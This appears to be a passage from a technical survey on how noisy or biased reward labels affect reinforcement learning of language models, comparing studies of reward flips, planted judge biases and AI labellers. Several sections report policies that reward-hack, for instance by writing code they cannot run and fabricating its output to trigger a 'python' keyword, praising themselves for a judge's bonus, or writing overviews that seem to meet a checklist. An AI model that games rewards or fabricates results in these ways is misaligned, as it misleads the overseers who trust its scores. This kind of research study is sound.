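The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain the pattern. Reversing all the rewards in a group negates every advantage, so with a 10% chance of reversal, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. If all eight responses in a group are right, reversal makes them all look wrong, and every advantage stays at zero. Flipping the rewards of single responses at the same rate gives at least one of the eight a wrong reward 57% of the time. If all eight are right and exactly one is flipped, that response gets an advantage of −2.6 despite being right. Groups in which every response is right become common as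 the policy improves, so errors on single responses add more noise late in training.

With whole-group reversals, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20%, lost 2 points at 30%, and lost much more at 40% and above. The evidence is limited. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, the held-out set had only 90 problems, and most of the runs with other kinds of flip used one or two random seeds. On graduate-level science questions, reversal rates of 5% and 30% made no visible difference, but each result comes from a single run.

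Plesner and colleagues also resampled the errors each time a problem recurred in training, so over several passes most of the rewards for any one problem were right. A real labeller with a systematic error would repeat it on every pass. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.704, far below every score in the table.

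Rad and colleagues tested the prediction that the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and varied the rates of false positives and false negatives. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. At $J = 0.3$, according to Gupta and Joshi, the policy solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% in the clean run. The policy started at about 13%, so it improved roughly 40% as much as in the clean run when most errors were false negatives, and 20% as much when most were false positives.

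Plesner and colleagues could not have found such a difference with whole-group errors. If their code marks all the right answers in a group wrong, or all the wrong answers right, but not both, every response gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates therefore has no effect. Studies with the same $J$ can reach different conclusions about which error is worse because they added the errors at different levels.

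Other training settings matter too. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in *Noise-corrected GRPO* lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but no clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Errors can also harm performance outside the training task. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, which the survey also covers, a small Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9.

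### Errors that the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors that depend on what the policy writes. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The program that checked the answers made one kind of error, which differed from run to run. In one run, for example, it accepted any response containing the word "python". Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. The table shows their accuracy after training.

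| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
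| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had such different effects because each came with its own style of answer. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, all the responses in a group got the same reward, so learning stopped and accuracy plateaued. With "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run, made up the output, and gave that number as its answer. It was rewarded every time, and it lost the ability to do the arithmetic. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

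Egashira and colleagues also made the keywords work only some of the time. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted in 80% of cases, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy ignored the keyword and training went almost as well as in the clean run.

Comparing average rewards explains much of this. Suppose the keyword gets wrong answers accepted with probability $f$, and ordinary responses are right with probability $a$. A response in the "python" style is almost never right, so its average reward is about $f$, while that of an ordinary response is $a$. At $f = 0.5$, the keyword stops increasing the average reward once the policy gets half the sums right. At $f = 1$, it increases the reward whenever the policy makes any mistakes. "Certainly" is different because it doesn't interfere with the arithmetic. A response that contains it has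 an average reward of $f + (1-f)a$, which is more than $a$ for any $f$ above zero if the policy still makes mistakes. In the "Certainly" runs, the damage shrank as $f$ fell.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big],$$

where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that the response $y$ would have under correct rewards. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than others in their group. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs are typical.

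| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was about half as common, and the policy dropped it even though it earned a reward whenever it appeared. Presumably the policy learned to do the sums before the phrase had spread, and an ordinary answer then earned nearly as much as one containing the phrase.

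The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. Accuracy could collapse even when the false positive rate started very low, because the rate rose as the policy learned what triggered false positives. Another experiment compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made strictly fewer errors but did more damage, probably because it taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

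False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. At first almost no right answers earned a reward, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than in the clean run. A policy can avoid false negatives by changing its style, as long as some right answers still earn a reward.

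The same planted error can also be harmless for one policy and serious for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during the run, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. Accepting near misses only stalled the other two models, but it made this model's accuracy collapse at all but the strictest threshold. The model could already get close to the right answer, and the reward did not favor exact answers over accepted near misses.

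### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Arithmetic is very different from the open-ended tasks for which developers use AI labellers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language-model judge on two tasks closer to that use, following instructions and answering health questions. The judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on each task, for a total of eight runs.

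By their definition, exploitation began when the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. This happened in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun in any run. It compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common among unsuccessful responses.

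| Bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy took longer to start exploiting features that were correlated with failure. This is weak evidence because there were only six runs, but it agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's link to success affects whether it spreads. Once exploitation had begun, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the layout spread most slowly. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost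 no difference to the speed of exploitation once it had begun.

The policy exploited the blessing bonus only on health questions and the layout bonus only on instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that each feature was too rare on the other task for the policy to find in the time available. If so, a few hundred steps without exploitation are weak evidence that a longer run would also avoid it.

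All six exploited biases left the policy worse at its task than clean training did, but by very different amounts. On health questions, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with the bias towards certain words and to 43.2 with the blessing. It fell to 36.1 with self-praise, which the policy had begun to exploit last. How late a policy begins to exploit a bias is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the bias will do.

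One limitation is that Wang and colleagues' "clean" reward also came from a language-model judge, which has its own biases. Gupta and Joshi describe other experiments in which researchers damaged the rubric instead of the judge. Reversing the criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out caused a much gentler decline.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier "good enough", but *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer keys. An earlier study, *Spurious Rewards*, had used the same data and found that training on wrong keys came within 5 points of training on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys with GPT-5 Pro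 and by hand, and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were actually correct.

A model trained only on wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the maths benchmarks, the drop in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

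Part of the disagreement is about wording, since Lv and colleagues write of robustness and Zhu and Kang of destruction after measuring losses of similar size. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Lv and colleagues' MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making 50% of the answer keys wrong lowered Zhu and Kang's by a little over 3. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ.

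The rest of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. A wrong key gives the same wrong reward on every pass through the data, so more training doesn't average it out as it does with Plesner and colleagues' fresh errors. These keys also matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so training reinforced those mistakes and always marked the right answers as wrong. The average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model reproduced its own mistakes more easily than it produced right answers. When the model could make several attempts at each problem, the share it solved was up to 6.1 points lower after training than before.

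The same could happen in RLAIF if the labeller shares the policy's misconceptions, which is most likely when a model judges itself. The labeller would then misjudge answers that the policy already writes often, so the policy would not need to discover a trigger.

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. These losses were larger than most of those from random flips, and occurred in much larger models. But each run went through the small training set ten times, which gave the models many chances to learn the mistakes.

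The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the kind of error. Policies often lose only a few points with 20% or 30% of fresh random errors. Repeated errors that match the policy's own mistakes do more damage as they become more common. When the policy can trigger an error, the error's rate before training predicts almost nothing about the damage.

### Improvement under random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are random, which complicates all of these comparisons. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. $J$ is zero for a random reward, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.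 Gupta and Joshi review the dispute over these results.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they say strengthens tendencies the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. They dispute the clipping explanation because they calculate that clipping's effect is too small to explain the gains, and because they found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and none of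 the three explanations has been generally accepted.

Egashira and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the sums from 20.6% to 53.3% before any training, by sampling with less randomness (a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1). This was about half of the improvement that clean training achieved. Any training that makes a model's output less random could therefore produce part of that gain, even if the rewards are poor and the model learns nothing new.

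Random rewards also differ from random answer keys. Random rewards go to right and wrong answers about equally often. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random answers, almost every response failed, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. The few responses that matched a random key may have caused much of this drop, because GRPO strongly reinforces a response that is the only success in its group.

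Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. When added errors reduce performance only slightly in such studies, part of the reason may be that the model would have improved with almost any reward. To check for this, Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards, using more than one family of models, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

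## Experiments that change the labeller or the form of its labels

Researchers can control errors exactly when they add them to the labels themselves, but real labellers make different kinds of mistakes. To study those, researchers change the labeller or the format of its labels, keep the prompts, starting policy and training method fixed, and compare the resulting policies. A new labeller changes the error rate, biases and confidence together, so it is hard to attribute a difference between two policies to accuracy alone. Many of these experiments also use open-ended tasks with no answer key, so people or another model must judge which policy is better.

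### Labels from different models and prompts

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran several comparisons of this kind on Reddit summaries. In one, they changed only the labeller's prompt. Labels from a short prompt agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for a rationale agreed on 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt to the one trained with the short prompt 59% of the time, a large effect for a gain of 1.9 points in agreement. In another comparison, they replaced the labeller with a much smaller model whose labels agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, which seemed to make little difference to the trained policy. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators preferred each policy to the starting one, before and after a correction for length.

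| Source of the labels | Label agreement with people | Reward model accuracy | Preferred to starting policy | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Largest model, detailed prompt | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Largest model, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Smallest model, detailed prompt | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Chance may explain part of the puzzle. The difference between 71% and 68% is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the separate evaluation that compared the two prompts, the largest model's detailed labels gave a win rate of 67%, so the result for one labelling method varied by more than the apparent effect of switching to the smallest model. The 59% preference is significant, but the test covers only variation among summaries and evaluators, not variation between training runs, and each prompt had only one trained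 policy. Lee and colleagues also chose each final policy from four high-scoring checkpoints, using another AI judge and reading a dozen examples by hand, which could have hidden some of the harm done by poor labels.

Length explains another part. Correcting for length reduces the preference for the detailed prompt from 59% to 55%. This is closer to the preference of about 54% that the win rates of 67% and 63% against the same starting policy would imply if a single scale of quality explained all three comparisons. However, the correction is rough, and it also removes real quality if longer summaries are better because they contain more of the post.

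The figure of 62.7% probably also makes the smallest model's labels look worse than they were for training. Position decided its verdict in over half the pairs. If it was about equally confident in both orders, averaging them gave these pairs soft labels close to 0.5, which can count as errors but only ask the reward model for a score gap near zero. The reward model then averaged over tens of thousands of labels. Its accuracy was only 8 points lower than with the largest model's labels, although the labels themselves were 15 points less accurate. (The two accuracies come from different test pairs, so this comparison is approximate.)

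None of this explains why the reward model with 77.9% accuracy trained a worse policy than the one with 74.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy is related to a reward model's usefulness but may not reflect it well. The test pairs were summaries from an existing collection, not from the policy in training. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely the scores varied, which affects how fast a policy learns.

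Their dialogue experiments also show only a weak link between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet evaluators preferred the two policies about equally. For harmlessness, the AI-trained reward model was again less accurate, at 69.7% against 72.1%, but evaluators rated 88% of its policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. The human-trained reward models had an advantage in the accuracy test, since their training labels and the test labels came from the same source. The harmlessness test also used labels from people who had chosen the safer response in a pair, while the final evaluators judged each response on its own.

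Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat the starting policy 71% of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

### Scores instead of comparisons

Lee and colleagues got better results from the smallest model with direct RLAIF, in which it scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 74% of the time, or 65% at equal length. They preferred it to the policy trained on the same model's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. Changing the form of the feedback therefore seems to have helped more than switching to a much larger labeller. On helpful dialogue, where the scoring model was the same as the starting policy, direct RLAIF had a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% for ordinary RLAIF with the largest model.

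Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the absence of a reward model, which learns the labeller's preferences indirectly and from older responses. Scoring one summary at a time may also have helped, because it rules out position bias. The 62.7% measures how well this model compares pairs, and is weak evidence of how well it scores single summaries, which was its task here.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

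The experiments with added errors never changed the strength of the labels while leaving the preferred responses alone. Bai and colleagues did something close to that in 2022. When their labeller answered immediately, soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones, which they attributed to the soft labels being fairly well calibrated. When the labeller reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so soft labels were hardly different from hard ones. Bai and colleagues then clamped them, replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. For the range from 40% to 60%, the new label is

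$$p' = \min\big(\max(p,\,0.4),\,0.6\big).$$

Clamping the feedback model's probabilities to 20–80% improved the policy slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved it further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues used the 40–60% range for their main results.

A label of 0.99 sets a target score gap of 4.6, but the clamp limits every target gap to $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Since almost all the original probabilities were near 0 or 1, almost all the clamped labels must have been 0.4 or 0.6. On average, such labels have the same effect on the reward model as hard labels with 40% of them reversed at random, but without the noise that random reversals add. The clamped labels still show which response the labeller preferred, but they are no more informative than hard labels because they don't distinguish a narrow preference from a strong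 one.

The clamp may have helped for several reasons. If the labeller was right on 60% of the difficult pairs, a label of 0.6 was close to calibrated for those pairs, though too low for the easy ones. Bai and colleagues also clamped only the AI labels for harmlessness, not the human labels for helpfulness, so harmlessness had less influence on the reward model's combined score. They kept the same reinforcement learning settings for every run. Unless another step rescaled the rewards, smaller score gaps made the KL penalty relatively stronger, which would also discourage extreme responses. Raising the penalty or giving the harmlessness labels less weight might have worked as well.

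Bai and colleagues call these improvements qualitative and give no scores for the different formats. The comparison is good evidence that overconfident labels can make a policy worse, but it doesn't measure how much calibration matters. Their measured results suggest that better accuracy from reasoning had a modest effect. The policy trained on clamped labels from a labeller that reasoned was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels from a labeller that answered immediately.

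Averaging the verdicts from several sampled rationales also produces soft labels, but it may reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples and found that agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 76.2% when they sampled with a little randomness, and to 72.8% with more. Bai and colleagues, however, saw a small gain from averaging five. Lee and colleagues used soft labels in all their main experiments but did not compare policies trained on soft and hard labels.

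Gupta and Joshi describe a more recent experiment that compared two ways of using a very imprecise checker. The policy trained without an answer key, treating its own most common answer as correct, and the checker helped decide which answers to trust. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. When its approval only gave an answer more weight in the vote, training worked better than plain voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used the checker as a filter, discarding every answer it did not approve, results got worse. This suggests that an unreliable checker can help if other evidence can override its errors.

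### Better labels for some kinds of prompt

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) changed label accuracy in a more targeted way. It used GPT-3.5 to label responses to 18,500 varied prompts. In the basic version, GPT-3.5 reasoned about each pair of responses and scored both, once in each order. Human checks showed that this worked well on open questions but was no better than guessing on multiple-choice ones, because GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

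The hybrid version gave the labeller an answer key for mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. GPT-3.5 first checked each final answer against the key, and any right answer beat any wrong one. If both answers were right, it then compared their reasoning. If both were wrong, the pair counted as a tie and had no effect on training. Labels for the other prompts stayed the same. The table shows the accuracy of the labels and the share of responses that satisfied human evaluators, who required a response to be honest, harmless and helpful.

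| Type of prompt | Label accuracy, basic | Label accuracy, hybrid | Satisfied, starting policy | Satisfied, basic | Satisfied, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% | 62.9% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

With basic labels, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 58.1% of the time, although fewer of its responses were satisfactory. Its responses were better presented but less often correct. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting policy gave the line, while the trained policy added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately. Preference comparisons alone would not have shown this decline. With hybrid labels, evaluators preferred the trained policy about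 as often, at 56.9%, but the proportion of satisfactory responses rose.

The human evaluation used only 240 prompts, 20 of each type, so the fall in satisfaction with basic labels amounts to 11 prompts and the rise with hybrid labels to five. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming give stronger evidence. The average score was 47.3 before training. After 360 steps it had fallen to 39.4 with basic labels but was still 47.3 with hybrid ones. With longer training, both policies' scores declined. The best checkpoints were much closer, at 47.1 and 47.5, so poor labels lowered scores mainly when training went on too long.

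More accurate labels did not always improve the skill they covered. The mathematics labels became 24 points more accurate, but the policy got no better at mathematics. Satisfaction was higher than with basic labels on summarizing, rewriting and classification, even though the labels for those tasks had not changed. Perhaps the better labels trained the reward model to weight correctness more than presentation, which also affected the other tasks, but with 20 prompts of each type these results could be due to chance. The hybrid version also added 1,000 harmful prompts to the training data, but leaving them out did not reduce the gains on the standard tests.

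The difference was not apparent from the reward models' accuracy. At their best, they matched 85.0% of held-out basic labels and 85.7% of held-out hybrid labels. Each was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so a reward model that had learned to reproduce GPT-3.5's mistakes would score well.

Using correct answers to write a judge's criteria also helps. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained on rubrics written with the help of reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

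### When the labeller has little left to teach

A labeller's value also depends on the policy's earlier training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) separated two roles that strong models have in training. A teacher writes example answers for the policy to imitate, and a critic then labels pairs of responses. Many open models at the time had been trained with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a teacher's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used DPO with a critic's labels on the rest.

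When the policies had learned from GPT-3.5's answers, training on GPT-4's preference labels raised the win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than 10 points for most of them. But imitating GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, with no preference labels, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its labels added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar. The critic was the same model throughout and presumably about equally accurate, but its labels were far more useful when the policy had learned from a weaker teacher.

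The way Sharma and colleagues built the pairs helps explain this. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy. If GPT-4 wrote the teacher's answer and also judged the pair, it probably preferred its own answer most of the time, and training on the label then taught the policy to imitate GPT-4, as the imitation stage already had. They built the pairs this way because it gave better policies than pairing two of the policy's own responses.

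They also describe a simple simulation in which every label is correct. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the policy's on the 40th. Learning from 500,000 labelled pairs of the policy's own answers improves the policy, but imitating the teacher improves it more, because the pairs contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's. In such a case the policy would benefit from better answers to label, but not from a better labeller.

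The critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt in both roles, so a policy that learned the critic's mistakes would have scored well for them. Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to give AI feedback the best chance of looking useful, which makes its failure to beat imitation more convincing. But the experiment can't measure how much harm the critic's errors did.

### Very small labellers trained for the task

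Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested how small a labeller can be. They fine-tuned OPT-125M (125 million parameters) on part of HH-RLHF, a human-labelled collection of conversation pairs. They then used it to give hard labels to the remaining pairs and trained a larger policy on those labels with DPO. A separate reward model scored the policy's answers.

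A policy with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 on average when trained on the small model's labels, 4.91 with labels from a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, 4.63 with the original human labels and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 was only prompted, while the other two labelling models had been trained on tens of thousands of human choices. The four scores are effectively tied, because when Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data, the standard deviation was about 0.35, nearly as large as the range from 4.52 to 4.91. For all seven policies in the main comparisons, training on the small model's labels gave a higher score than training on the human labels, but when GPT-4 compared answers directly, it judged the two kinds of policy about equally good.

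The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained policies on five sets of labels to see why this low agreement did so little harm.

| Labels used in training | Agreement with human labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels with a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Small model, only pairs where it agreed with people | 100% | 4.78 |
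| Small model, only pairs where it disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Reversed human labels on a random 39.4% of pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

The model scored about 2.2 before fine-tuning. Labels that contradicted people on every pair raised the score to 4.01 in one case and lowered it to 1.53 in another, so agreement alone predicts very little. The two cases differed in the size of the mistakes. Where the small model agreed with people, the response it chose scored 2.27 higher than the other on average. Where it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 lower on average, and in 44.3% of those pairs the scoring model gave its choice a higher score than the human annotator's. Most of the small model's apparent errors were therefore close calls, and some were probably errors by the annotator.

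The average quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses captures this better than accuracy does. It was 1.52 for the human labels and 1.23 for the small model's. Reversing a random 39.4% of the human labels would give them the same accuracy as the small model's, but would multiply their gap by $1 - 2 \times 0.394$, leaving 0.32, or about a quarter of the small model's gap. The gap doesn't explain every result, since the policy improved on the disputed pairs, where the gap was negative. Before DPO, Tao and Li fine-tuned each policy to imitate the chosen responses, which were fairly good even when the small model had picked the slightly worse of the two.

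This experiment was an easy test for the labeller, because under DPO the policy could not search for text that the small model overrates. A labeller that works well for DPO may fail as a judge during reinforcement learning. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, the policy reached only 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the tests. Gupta and Joshi report 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model in the same role, close to the 0.90 of the clean runs.

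### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy's quality

A developer who could choose a labeller from its benchmark score would avoid many expensive training runs. *VerifyBench* (2025) offers evidence that such scores can guide the choice for tasks with an answer key. Its benchmark tests how well a judge can tell whether a response matches a reference answer. The researchers trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using judges with different scores as the source of reward, and the judges that did well on the benchmark improved the policy more. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

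The harm at 81% accuracy is surprising, because random errors at that rate should only slow learning. A judge that classifies 81% of right answers and 81% of wrong answers correctly has a $J$ of 0.62, and Lv and colleagues' policy improved greatly even at a $J$ of 0.2. The weaker judges' mistakes must have been more harmful than random ones, or more common on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark. *VerifyBench* attributes the decline to "substantial bias in reward assignment".

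A judge's size matters less than how hard its task is. Qwen3-4B, one of the judges that clearly improved the policy, is about the same size as the model that did so badly in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. But Qwen3-4B had to compare an answer with a key, which is much easier than predicting whether a program will pass its tests.

Higher accuracy can also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model trained to check answers, which is far more accurate than Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, but improved results by only 0.8 points when used as the source of reward. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In the same study, policies learned to put their final answers in the format that Math-Verify accepts, after which many of the mistakes that had made it less accurate than xVerify on a fixed test no longer occurred.

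A less accurate judge can train a better policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write a list of requirements for each instruction, and a judge checks the response against each one. Each requirement should cover a single aspect of quality and be easy to verify, because the researchers expected false positives to do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two finished responses. Training also requires a reward that rises when the policy fixes a particular fault, and a checklist may provide that more reliably than a general impression of quality.

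Checklists did not prevent exploitation. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because an overview can seem to meet every requirement. Fixed tests may miss such problems even when designed to find them. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for reasoning steps that resisted deliberate attacks before training, but a policy later learned to exploit it.

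These exceptions are compatible with the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found between RewardBench 2 scores and the usefulness of reward models. Malik and colleagues compared reward models with one another, whereas the exceptions mostly compare different kinds of labeller, such as a rule and a language model. A benchmark score is probably most useful for choosing between labellers of the same kind that will do the same job.

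### Why an accuracy threshold does not transfer

For the judges and mathematics problems in *VerifyBench*, a judge starts to help at an accuracy somewhere between 81% and 92%. A threshold in that range would exclude every AI labeller in Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments and the small model in Tao and Li's, all of which improved their policies. Those labellers would pass a threshold of 60%, but so would the *VerifyBench* judges that made their policy worse.

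One reason is that accuracy depends on how many test pairs are close. Suppose a labeller is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. It scores 75% on a test with equal numbers of each and 59% on a test where nine in ten pairs are close. The lower score matters more for mathematics, where one of two similar solutions can be wrong, than for summaries of nearly equal quality.

Measured accuracy also depends on what the labels are compared with. A judge that sees an answer key can come close to 100%, but even an excellent labeller would score well below that on HH-RLHF, where people often disagree.

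For judges that pass or fail single responses, the threshold can also move during training. If a judge passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 25% of right ones throughout training, $J$ stays at 0.70, but its accuracy changes with the policy. When the policy gets 10% of its answers right, the judge is 93% accurate, which is above the level that helped in *VerifyBench*. When the policy gets 90% right, the judge is 77% accurate, which is below the level that did harm.

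## Training runs checked against an independent standard

A labeller's accuracy before training is a weak guide to what happens once a policy has trained for hundreds of steps to raise its scores. Researchers observe this directly by training a policy on a real labeller's feedback and saving copies along the way. They score each copy twice, once with the labeller and once with a measure not used in training, such as an answer key, human raters or a stronger judge. The researchers don't add errors to the labeller, so any error the policy exploits was already present in a labeller that developers might use.

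For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. It also counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The table uses invented numbers to show what exploitation would look like.

| Training step | Training judge's score | Reference judge's score | Gap |
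|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The gap at step 0 means only that the training judge is more lenient. Both scores rise over the first 200 steps, so the early improvement is probably real. After that, the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference score falls, so a developer who saw only the training judge's score would think the policy was still improving.

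*Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in either judge moves its whole curve up or down, so it cannot widen the gap between the two curves. But if the reference judge dislikes long answers and the policy starts writing longer ones, the bias grows during training, and the gap will widen even if the answers are just as good.

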